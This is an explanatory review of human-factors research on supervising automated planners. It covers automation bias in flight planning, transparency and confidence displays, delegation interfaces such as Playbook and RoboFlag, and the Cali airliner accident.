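Airline dispatchers plan and follow flights from the ground, so their work is closer to a drone supervisor's. Layton, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (1993). Smith, McCoy and Layton then analysed results from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997). They concluded that when people see a suggestion early in their own evaluation, it can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives.

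The follow-up makes it less likely that the effect on people's thinking was limited to pilots, but it is weaker support for any particular error rate. The pilots appear to be the same 30 as before, so only the dispatchers add new evidence, and the two groups together provide only about 19 people per design.

Working dispatchers don't accept everything a computer suggests. In mid-2020, Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of Flyways, software that alerts dispatchers to possible route improvements. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to Aerospace America. This figure does not show how well they told good suggestions from bad ones. They may have rejected many useful changes, or they may have known about traffic and weather that the software had missed.

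### The tradeoff in other kinds of automation

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found a similar tradeoff in fields such as aviation and process control. It ranked the systems within each experiment by their degree of automation. The four stages that can be automated are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system ranks higher if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages.

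The analysis then calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of +1 means the outcome always rose as automation increased, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means no consistent pattern.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
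| Performance on the main task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Ratings of workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation but worse performance after a breakdown. Its correlation with workload fell just short of statistical significance, and the results of individual experiments conflicted.

The tradeoff looked much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. However, the −0.90 figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, run by teams that shared members. It is therefore thin evidence for a sharp boundary between the two kinds of automation, or for the design rule that a planning interface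 should analyse the options but leave the choice to the supervisor.

The flight-planning results fit the general pattern. Working out the fuel for a sketched route is analysis, while suggesting a route helps the pilot choose an action. The aided pilots did better on the Oakland flight, and somewhat more of them chose badly on the Cheyenne flight. But in the meta-analysis, the main measure of failure was how well people did the job by hand after the automation stopped working. The flight-planning computer kept working and suggested a bad route that looked much like its good ones, which may be harder to notice than a breakdown.

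Rank correlations also cannot tell a designer how much performance will rise or fall. That depends on how often the computer is wrong and how much harm a bad plan does. For a rough illustration, suppose that the numbers from the Oakland and Cheyenne flights were typical. An automatic suggestion would save eight minutes in 40% of ordinary cases, or 3.2 minutes per case. When the computer was wrong, people would accept a bad plan 30 percentage points more often. If the computer was wrong once in 100 cases, the benefits and costs would balance when a bad plan did as much harm as a delay of

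(0.99 × 3.2) / (0.01 × 0.30) = 1,056 minutes,

or nearly 18 hours. If the computer was wrong once in ten cases, the figure would fall to 96 minutes. On these assumptions, automatic suggestions would make sense for a drone whose worst likely outcome is a late parcel. They would be much harder to justify for an airliner that might fly between two growing storms.

### Showing the suggestion later

One possible remedy is to have supervisors make their own plan before they see the computer's. They would then have looked at the difficult parts of the problem and would have a plan to compare with the suggestion. In the 1997 flight-planning study, according to *Weasel* by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, a poor suggestion seemed to have a weaker effect when people had first explored the problem themselves. *Weasel* tested whether the same was true in military planning.

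The program Weasel lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces, given what the planner knows and assumes. Eighteen people with military experience each used it with three methods, one per scenario, in varying order. With one method, they made a list by hand and then had to choose between their list and Weasel's. With another, they made a list by hand and could revise it after seeing Weasel's. With the last, they saw Weasel's list first. Two judges scored the quality of the lists from 1 to 10.

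Weasel significantly improved the average quality of the lists. Most of the improvement came from people with less experience, whose scores with Weasel were close to those of the experts. The experts' scores did not change significantly.

In one scenario, however, Weasel left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches. Only one person made this mistake when working by hand. With Weasel's help, more people did, though the paper reports the number as three in one place and five in another. Of the five, three were experts and four had made their own list first.

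These counts are no real evidence that planning first made the mistake more or less likely. Two of the three methods involved planning first, so about 12 of the 18 people would have done so in this scenario. That makes the comparison roughly four out of 12 against one out of six. The result does show that planning first is not a reliable safeguard. If the higher count is correct, at least three people must have made a list without the mistake and then adopted Weasel's incomplete one.

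The study's method may have encouraged this. People had to choose between two whole lists, so anyone who wanted the good parts of Weasel's list also had to accept its omission. A planning interface could avoid this problem by letting the supervisor combine the two plans and by marking anything in the supervisor's plan that is missing from the computer's. Hayes and colleagues did not test such a display.

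Planning first also takes time. In the earlier fan-out example with waiting time, one person could supervise 3.4 drones. If making a plan by hand added another 30 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out would fall to 120/80 + 1 = 2.5. This would be a large loss for a safeguard with such uncertain benefits, and in an emergency there may be no time for it. Planning first may be more reasonable when plans are few and a bad one would do serious harm.

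A system can also help with the early stages of a decision without recommending anything. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of support for pilots. One recommends a decision in an emergency, which leads pilots to reason backwards from the recommendation. The other helps them assess their surroundings throughout the flight and gives no recommendation, to avoid biasing them. The pilot would then already know the situation when an emergency began. However, the pilot has to find a solution without the computer's search, which is how the sketching pilots lost time and fuel.

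### Showing several options

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could show the best route in each direction, such as one north of the storm and one south. The supervisor would then have to look at the data to choose between them, but would not have to search for efficient routes by hand.

This would probably have helped on the Oakland flight, where the sketching pilots who went south had trouble finding the efficient route. It is less clear whether it would have helped on the Cheyenne flight. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion had already worked out routes in more than one direction, and some of them still rejected the western route because of its turbulence. A display of several options therefore needs to show how they compare on everything that matters. A table with a row for each route and columns for fuel, time, turbulence and distance from the nearest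 storm would make it harder to reject one route for a fault while overlooking a worse fault in another route.

Several options can also share the same flaw. For example, the computer may treat the forecast as certain for every route on the list. Layton and colleagues warned that people might fixate on the options shown and not notice that all of them were poor or that a better one was missing. The interface should therefore let people sketch another route.

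Comparing options also takes time, but sometimes less than working without them. In an evaluation of an emergency landing planner, pilots could turn a dial to sort the most promising landing sites. This improved their choice of site in most of the cases tested. They took longer to choose on average, but finished the task sooner in unfamiliar emergencies.

### Letting the computer criticise the person's plan

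In a critiquing system, the person makes the plan and the computer flags possible problems. Making the plan still draws the supervisor's attention to the difficult parts, and the computer can catch oversights such as the unopened wind map. On the Oakland flight, it might have shown the pilots who went south that a northern route would save eight minutes.

Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues developed a critiquing system for blood-bank staff, who identify antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. The system checked their work as they went and warned them about likely mistakes. Staff made fewer errors with it than without it. This is encouraging for critiquing in general, but blood-bank staff follow an established laboratory procedure, which gives the computer clear steps to check. A supervisor rerouting a drone around a storm may have several acceptable ways to proceed.

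A critic can also be brittle. If the flight-planning computer had criticised routes for the Cheyenne flight using its usual assumptions, it would have flagged the turbulence on the western route and nothing on the eastern one. This might have led a pilot to change a good plan. A critic should therefore check for things the planner leaves out. Layton and colleagues proposed a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or a planner that does not display such routes. Both would require the program to allow for errors in the forecast.

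Critiquing saves less time than automatic planning because the supervisor still has to make the plan. It also interrupts the supervisor, and a critic that often flags sound plans will have the same problems as any other alert with many false alarms. Some messages, such as a note about eight minutes of extra flying time, can wait until the supervisor submits the plan, but a warning about a storm is more useful before the supervisor has planned the rest of the route.

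## Does showing the automation's reasoning help people catch bad plans?

A supervisor who starts from the computer's plan may never come across the fact that makes it a bad one, such as a storm the computer left out. Showing the computer's reasoning along with its plan may help. Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows the automation's aims, reasoning and expected outcomes.

Transparency could in principle reduce both misuse and disuse. Seeing the computer's reasoning could help someone reject a route because the computer ignored a storm, or accept a long detour because it is necessary. So far, experiments have found much better evidence that transparency reduces disuse than that it reduces misuse.

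### One recommendation at three levels

Much of this research uses a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what an interface should show about the automation. The table applies the model to a hypothetical recommendation for the coastguard operator.

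| Level | What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | "Goal: search the southern bay before dark. Send Drone 2 by the coastal route." |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "Drone 1 is faster but low on fuel. The coastal route avoids the fog. Wind: calm." |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | "Arrival at 16:10. Search complete by 17:00. Fuel on return: 25–35%." |

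Suppose a strong headwind is blowing along the coast and the computer's data doesn't include it. With level 1 alone, the operator sees nothing wrong. With level 2, the operator can catch the mistake if they read the line about the wind and know the real conditions. Level 3 alone could make things worse, because its reassuring fuel figure doesn't account for the headwind.

Chen and colleagues did not think every interface needed all three levels. They suggested that an operator in a hurry might manage with the proposed action and its projected outcome. This is risky in cases like the headwind example, because the projection contains the same mistake as the plan and the operator can't see the plan's reasoning.

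Chen and colleagues also said that a successful transparent interface should make people more likely both to accept right advice and to override wrong advice. They did not expect it always to increase trust, because people who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They expected the extra information to add to workload, although good graphics might limit the increase.

### An early positive result

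Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For every mission, the computer recommended one plan and offered a backup. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency.

People became better at both accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones as transparency increased, according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of such experiments. The participants did not take longer to decide or report a higher workload. Chen and colleagues had hoped for this improvement but had expected a trade-off, which the review did not find.

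*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports similar findings from user tests of two interfaces based on the model, one for soldiers working with a ground robot and one for managing a team of different robotic vehicles. With transparency, people and automation performed better together, and people's trust matched the automation's abilities more closely. But the team that built the interfaces also reported the tests, and overall performance can improve without people catching more bad plans.

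### Fewer good plans rejected, but no more bad plans caught

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments in which a computer recommends one of two vehicles for each mission. Gegoff and colleagues' planning interface was built for this task. Participants can check every recommendation themselves because the routes, hazards and weighted criteria are always on the screen.

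With low transparency, the display shows little of the computer's reasoning beyond the weight it gives each criterion. With high transparency, it also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each criterion and shows the computer's scores as bar charts. A hazard symbol above a bar means the computer took that hazard into account, and a number shows how much the hazard changed the score. The symbol is therefore absent if the computer missed a thunderstorm, and the number is wrong if it misjudged the storm's effect. On some missions, the computer makes an error too small to change which vehicle is better, so participants who reject the advice whenever they find a mistake will sometimes reject correct advice.

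In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students completed 100 missions with each display. The computer recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. The table applies the students' average rates to 400 missions, 300 with a right recommendation and 100 with a wrong one.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted (correct acceptance) | 258 | 273 |
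| Right plans rejected (disuse) | 42 | 27 |
| Wrong plans rejected (correct rejection) | 72 | 73 |
| Wrong plans accepted (misuse) | 28 | 27 |
| Errors of both kinds | 70 | 54 |

Students made 23% fewer errors with high transparency, but 15 of the 16 errors they avoided were rejections of good plans. Their rate of rejecting bad plans was one percentage point higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to make a true gain of more than about six points unlikely.

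Students also decided faster with high transparency, taking 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7. They rated their workload as slightly lower and the computer as more trustworthy and easier to use. The display would have looked like a complete success if the study had measured only speed, overall accuracy and these ratings.

Students became better at telling right plans from wrong ones (sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15), but they also became more willing to accept whatever the computer recommended (response bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39). Both changes made students more likely to accept right plans, but their effects on wrong plans almost cancelled out. Applying the earlier formulas to the average rates suggests that if the students' bias had stayed the same, they would have rejected about 77% of wrong plans instead of 73%.

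In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments. They found that high transparency helped people accept correct recommendations, tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones (sensitivity), and decide faster, and that it lowered their workload ratings. It also made people more inclined to agree with the automation, and did not reliably help them reject incorrect recommendations. The two newest experiments had not found a significant gain in sensitivity on their own, so the pooled gain depends heavily on the four earlier ones.

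All six experiments used much the same task, so the pattern is well established for that task but may not apply to others. Tatasciore and colleagues report that more transparency lowered both sensitivity and correct rejection in a related experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. That experiment was evidently not in the pool, since sensitivity rose in all four of the earlier experiments that were pooled.

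### What this means for safety

Whether a transparent display makes an operation safer depends on which error causes the harm. If rejecting a good plan means sending a slower drone to someone who is drowning, a display that reduces such rejections by about a third could save lives. It offers very little protection if the main danger is approving a route through a storm.

The difference grows when the computer is rarely wrong. If 100 of its 10,000 recommendations were wrong, then at the rates in the table, high transparency would reduce disuse from 1,386 cases to 891, but misuse only from 28 to 27. The real rates would probably change too, because people tend to check less when a system has a good record.

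Designers should therefore not rely on a display of the computer's reasoning to help people catch bad plans unless they have tested the display with bad plans. It may still be worth having because it saves time and helps people avoid rejecting good plans.

These experiments do not show why people caught so few additional wrong plans. Participants may have ignored the extra information or looked at it without understanding it. The researchers recommend eye tracking to find out which.

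The display's design may also have contributed. To discover that the computer missed a thunderstorm, a participant has to compare the bar chart with the map and notice that a symbol is missing from the chart, which looks just as tidy when the computer is wrong. An interface could instead list all the hazards on a route and mark the ones the computer used, so that a missed storm would stand out, but the experiments did not test this.

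Showing the evidence behind the reasoning might also help. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) designed explanations for drones that search for missing people. In one of their simulated missions, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. A message such as "Person detected, now tracking" would explain the drone's behaviour but not reveal the mistake. The researchers therefore included the relevant video frames in the explanation so the operator could see the ball.

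The recommendation may be part of the problem, because it gives people an answer to agree with. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, argued that it might be better to give people the additional information and let them decide for themselves. They designed an experiment to separate the effects of the information and the recommendation, giving participants no, medium or high additional information, with or without a recommendation. In the pooled experiments, both displays included a recommendation, so the increase in agreement must have come from adding information to it. Those experiments cannot show whether the same information would bias people without a recommendation.

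### Does it help to show how confident the computer is?

A computer could also warn the supervisor when its advice is more likely to be wrong. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, so four out of every five wrong recommendations came with the lower confidence.

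The confidence labels changed how often students accepted or rejected plans but did not improve their overall accuracy. Students rejected 74% of wrong plans when the label showed some confidence, but only 64% when it showed high confidence. They also accepted fewer right plans when confidence was low, 87% compared with 91%. Their sensitivity was 1.98, almost identical to the 1.99 for students who saw no labels.

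In every 50 highly confident recommendations, five were wrong. The students caught about three of them but also rejected about four good plans, so they were right 88% of the time, compared with 90% if they had accepted every plan. With the somewhat confident recommendations, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 60% if they had accepted every plan. Checking improved accuracy only for the somewhat confident recommendations, although catching three bad plans could still be worth rejecting four good ones if a bad plan does enough harm.

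Other studies of confidence displays have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an automated aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

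A confidence label also depends on the computer's ability to detect when it is likely to be wrong. A planner with no data about a storm may assign high confidence to a route through it.

### Does transparency make up for unreliable automation?

People are more likely to reject correct advice from a system that is often wrong. In a study of 193 people, Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency could prevent this. The computer gave accurate information and the correct recommendation on either 65% or 90% of missions. All participants saw the computer's final scores, and half also saw which hazards it had included and how each one changed the scores.

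People who saw only the computer's final scores had a significantly lower hit rate when the computer was less reliable, but its reliability made no significant difference to the hit rate of people who saw its full reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. This suggests that they could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the computer's record.

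The benefit may be exaggerated because the researchers counted a hit only when participants both accepted a good plan and correctly judged the computer's information. The full display showed directly which hazards the computer had used, which made that judgement easier. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better judgements of the information rather than from accepting more good plans.

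Showing the computer's full reasoning did not keep people from trusting the more reliable computer too much. When that computer's plans were wrong, people who saw the full reasoning rejected 65% of them, and people who saw only the final scores rejected 67%. People who saw the full reasoning of the less reliable computer rejected 76% of its wrong plans.

The drop from 76% to 65% is uncertain because each person with the more reliable computer saw at most 12 wrong plans, so the drop amounts to about one plan per person. But people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right, so they may read its explanations less carefully.

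### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, published between 2014 and early 2021. The results were generally positive but depended on the task. When people had to approve or reject proposals, transparency tended to improve accuracy without adding to workload. The results were moderately positive when people supervised automation and stepped in if necessary. Studies in which people only watched showed no clear pattern, partly because most of them did not measure performance.

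*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. According to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed, improved situation awareness, and made people depend more on the automation.

By contrast, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because ten studies with varied results may be too few to settle the question, even if transparency helps in some of them.

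Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as an improvement. Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment would look like a clear success in a review of overall accuracy but a failure in a review of wrong plans caught. Self-ratings and tests can also give different results. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved situation awareness on SAGAT, a test of what people know, but not on a questionnaire in which they rated their own awareness.

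Researchers also use the word "transparency" for different things. Sargent and colleagues applied it to raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works. Even studies based on the three-level model have put different information at the same level. A designer cannot tell from an average across such varied displays whether a particular one will work.

Few of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review tested professional operators, which is another reason for caution. Twelve of the 17 used students or members of the public, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. Four used people with relevant experience: ordinary car drivers in two, airline pilots in one and nuclear operators in one.

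### What happens with professional operators?

In the nuclear study, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed control-room operators. In the first two, the new displays showed what the automation was doing to each piece of equipment, often next to its symbol on the screen. The automation also announced its actions aloud. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators responded faster, noticed more problems, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex.

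In the third experiment, the automation started up the whole plant by itself. Operators had extra displays that listed its past, current and next actions and any alerts. This time, transparency did not improve their situation awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals, and they noticed fewer problems in the plant.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators had trouble watching the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This fits the earlier findings on information load. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it is unclear which change caused the problem. Designers have good reason to put explanations next to the vehicle or equipment they describe, but this evidence does not prove that doing so would have helped.

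The airline pilots acted as ground operators who had to find alternative landing sites for aircraft. A computer recommended a diversion, and the pilots had to check whether it was valid. They checked the recommendations less when the computer was more transparent. This may have saved time when the recommendation was right, but it could be dangerous when it was wrong. It suggests that professional experience does not stop people from using an explanation as a substitute for checking.

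Van de Merwe and colleagues propose a display for ship navigators using a collision-avoidance system. It would outline the objects the system has detected, label them with the system's classifications, show which ones the ship might hit and highlight the best of several courses. A navigator could compare the outlines with the view from the bridge and notice a small boat that the system had missed. This check would work even if the system's account of its reasoning were incomplete.

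Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable results in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They tested 24 US Army aviators on a computer task that combined four simultaneous jobs. The software estimated each pilot's workload and could take over some of the work. In the transparent conditions, the display showed the automation's state and its reasons. The researchers also varied whether the handover was voluntary or forced.

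Transparent displays increased pilots' workload and made them worse at multitasking, monitoring the system, understanding the situation and anticipating what would come next. Transparency did not significantly increase their trust. Plain displays with voluntary handovers gave the best results overall, and transparent displays with forced handovers gave the worst.

These results are compatible with the vehicle-choice experiments because the tasks were different. The students made one decision at a time and had nothing else to do while reading the explanation, whereas the Army pilots had to read it while doing other jobs. The pilots were also not judging whether a proposed plan was right, so the study does not show how transparency would have affected misuse.

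Supervising several vehicles can create the same problem. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which several drones explained their actions. A drone might report that it was flying lower and more slowly because it had detected mist. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or verify all of them.

### Showing the reasoning only when someone needs it

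Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with explanations available on request or during selected parts of a mission. This would leave more room on the screen and give a busy supervisor less to read, but the supervisor would have to ask for an explanation at the right time.

In two 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let 73 and 88 students choose whether to use the high-transparency display. The students selected it on 41% of missions, although it took no extra time to load and did not clutter the screen much. Across both experiments, 33 students never selected it. When students could choose, they were no better at telling right plans from wrong ones than when either display was fixed, and they did not reject more wrong plans.

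In the first experiment, students were more likely to ask for the reasoning on missions they found difficult, but the stakes made little difference. They asked for it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, even though mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus. They had to choose before they saw the recommendation, so they could not wait to see whether a plan looked suspicious before deciding. In the second experiment they could ask at any time, but this did not improve their accuracy either.

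Practice may matter more than choice. In the first part of the second experiment, students with high transparency did no better than those with low transparency, but in the last part, the students with high transparency had significantly higher sensitivity. Trained operators who use the same display every day might therefore benefit more than these experiments suggest, although the studies of professionals show that experience alone is not enough.

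The software could also limit when it shows explanations. After many students lost track of events, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang changed their interface to show a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence fell below a set level. For other decisions, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting on its own. Operators have fewer explanations to read with this design, but they will not see one for a wrong decision if the drone's confidence is above that level.

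## How should a supervisor tell the system what to do?

The supervisor has to tell the computer what a plan is for before it can propose one. Detailed instructions take many entries, and the supervisor can make a slip in any of them. Brief instructions are quicker to give, but the computer fills in the rest with assumptions the supervisor may not know about.

### Four ways to order the same search

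Suppose the coastguard operator wants a drone to search the northern bay, a rectangle 4 km wide and 2 km deep. The drone's camera covers a strip 400 metres wide, so it has to fly five parallel lanes. A wind farm stands between the base and the bay. Each click or typed value counts as one entry.

With step-by-step commands, the operator places every point on the route. This takes ten points for the ends of the five lanes and two more to route the drone around the wind farm. Altitude, speed, the return to base and final approval bring the total to 16 entries. The drone does exactly what the operator entered, so a misplaced point can leave a gap between two lanes where the drone misses a boat.

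To give the system a goal, the operator draws the search box with two clicks, chooses "find a boat" and presses "approve". This takes only four entries, but the computer decides what counts as a good search. If it plans for speed, it may send the aircraft too high for the camera to pick out a small hull. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planning algorithms typically give fixed weights to the factors they consider. One remedy is to let operators adjust what the scheduler optimises. The coastguard operator could then put thoroughness above speed, but would have to understand what changing the weights does.

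Constraints are limits that any plan must respect, such as the limits on turbulence and rain in the flight-planning experiment. The coastguard operator might add four constraints to the goal, covering altitude, the wind farm, the battery reserve and the finishing time, for a total of eight entries.

The operator may forget a limit or set one so strictly that the computer never offers the best plan, as could happen with the western route on the Cheyenne flight. Limits can also conflict, leaving no possible plan. When this happened, the competition software that Kaufmann and colleagues describe relaxed some deadlines, for example by letting setup run a few minutes into the exploration period, and notified the supervisor in critical cases. A planning interface should always show which limit it has relaxed, because a smaller battery reserve may be more harmful than a late finish.

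A named routine is a ready-made procedure with settings the supervisor can change. For example, the supervisor chooses "area search", draws a box around the area, lowers the altitude and approves the plan, which takes five entries. The routine already includes the lane spacing, the battery reserve and a detour around known obstacles. The main risk is that the supervisor chooses the wrong routine or overlooks a default that doesn't suit the day's conditions.

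| Way of instructing | Entries | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step commands | 16 | A misplaced point leaves part of the bay unsearched |
| Goal | 4 | The computer's idea of a good search differs from the operator's |
| Constraints | 8 | A limit is missing, too strict or in conflict with another |
| Named routine | 5 | A default setting does not suit the conditions |

If the operator has a 1% chance of a slip in each entry, the chance of at least one slip is 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶) with step-by-step commands and 5% with the named routine. The difference grows with the size of the fleet. If five drones fly one lane each, selecting each drone and entering its route step by step takes nine entries per drone, or 45 in all, while giving the routine to the whole group takes six. But a slip in a brief instruction can do more damage. Drawing a box around the wrong bay sends all five drones there,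 whereas misplacing one point in a step-by-step route spoils one lane.

### Calling a play

People who delegate work to other people often use more than one of these methods. A manager may give an experienced colleague only the goal but spell out one important step. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) wanted supervisors to have the same flexibility with machines, through what they called a delegation interface. Its best-known form is Playbook, named after the playbooks used in team sports, where a captain calls a play and the players already know their parts.

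In a delegation interface, the supervisor can call a play such as "area search" and leave the details to the automation, or open the play and set some of them. The supervisor can also limit the automation's authority, for example by letting it choose its search lanes but requiring it to get approval before leaving the bay. Giving the automation more authority saves the supervisor more work, but the automation then makes more decisions that the supervisor has not seen.

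Smith, Layton and McCoy had proposed the same idea for flight planning in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*. A pilot could work at any level of detail, and the computer would handle whatever the pilot left open. In the search example, the operator could fix the first lane, since the boat's last radio call came from there, and let the computer arrange the other four.

Miller and Parasuraman expected delegation to improve situation awareness, balance workload and help people use automation more accurately. These benefits are plausible, but with a flexible interface the supervisor must also decide how much to delegate.

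### What RoboFlag showed

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in a simulated game called RoboFlag. Each participant supervised a team of up to eight robots that tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Participants could call plays, steer robots by placing waypoints, or do both, depending on the experiment.

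In the first of three experiments, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened the missions. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they rated their workload slightly higher. This is a good reason to keep manual control available, since a fixed set of plays will not fit every situation.

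The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an instruction could be and in whether participants could give a play to one robot or to several at once. The more flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight.

One possible reason is that eight robots left participants too little time to decide how to instruct each one. A person near their fan-out limit may do just as well with a single quick method. The experiment did not establish the cause, but the result is a reason not to assume that an interface's advantages in tests with a small fleet will carry over to a larger one.

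Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the tasks, which closely predicted how participants' workload varied between interfaces. Designers could use such a model to compare interfaces before building them. However, neither the workload predictions nor the game results show how often people called the wrong play, since a team can win despite bad instructions or lose after good ones. RoboFlag is therefore better evidence that delegation improves overall performance than that it prevents any particular error.

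### Working with a scheduler or against it

Some systems let the supervisor give only high-level instructions. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied a simulated network of different kinds of vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The operator approved a list of tasks but could not assign a task to a particular vehicle, because the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves.

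*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a scheduler that turned a button green and played a sound when it had a schedule that it rated better than the current one. The researchers limited these prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could accept the new schedule, reject it or try to change it, and could also request a new one at any time.

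More frequent prompts increased operators' workload and worsened overall system performance. At least a third of the operators ignored the set intervals, and about 35% said the planner frustrated them. Operators who considered new schedules when prompted performed significantly better and had a lower workload than those who ignored the prompts and replanned frequently on their own initiative. The journal published an *Erratum* by Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), but Clare and colleagues restated these main findings two years later.

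Operators chose for themselves whether to do what the scheduler asked, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't establish that operators should cooperate. People with video game experience cooperated more, for instance, and may also have been quicker with the controls. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards drones. The finding about prompt frequency is firmer because the researchers set the frequency themselves.

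Clare and colleagues then gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, which started with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. People changed the setting in 54 of the 87 sessions, but they tended to stay near the starting value.

| Starting interval | People who changed it, out of 29 | Median of the average interval used |
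|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 17 | 30 s |
| 45 s | 16 | 45 s |
| 120 s | 21 | 93 s |

The medians exclude sessions where someone turned the prompts off. Starting with more frequent prompts led to significantly lower performance, even though people could slow the prompts down. Clare and colleagues concluded that operators moderated their own workload by controlling how often they switched tasks. Still, making a poor default adjustable is not enough to correct it.

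The best interval also depends on the job. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, which appears to describe the same experiment, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. A coastguard operator following a drifting boat might therefore want fewer new schedules than one still searching for it.

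### How one letter sent an airliner the wrong way

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 flew into a mountain while descending at night towards Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The *Cali Accident Report* (Aeronautica Civil of Colombia, 1996) describes how two valid entries in the flight management computer did not do what the crew expected when they made them.

The controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a radio beacon north of the airport. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered a "direct to" command. The computer deleted every point between the aircraft and Cali, including Tulua. Shortly afterwards, the crew accepted an offer to land from the north, using an approach that began at Tulua. They used the computer to look for the beacon but did not realise they had already passed it.

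The crew also wanted to fly to Rozo, a beacon close to the runway. Their paper chart labelled it "R", so a pilot entered that letter. The computer listed 12 beacons with the identifier R, starting with the nearest, which was Romeo, in Bogotá, about 130 miles away. Rozo was not on the list. Colombia had given both beacons the same letter, but the database could not hold duplicates, so pilots had to type "ROZO" in full. Aeronautica Civil found no sign that the crew knew this.

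The autopilot turned the aircraft left, and it flew east for about a minute while still descending. The pilots noticed they were off course and turned right, back towards the runway, but by then there were mountains between the aircraft and the runway. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended.

The aircraft had a preview and a confirmation step. When investigators entered "R" in a simulator, a white dashed line appeared on the map, pointing east-northeast and running off the edge. When they pressed "execute", the line became solid magenta and the simulated aircraft turned to follow it. The airline also required pilots to check the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change of course. The crew did neither. Aeronautica Civil attributed this mainly to time pressure that the crew had created by accepting the new approach.

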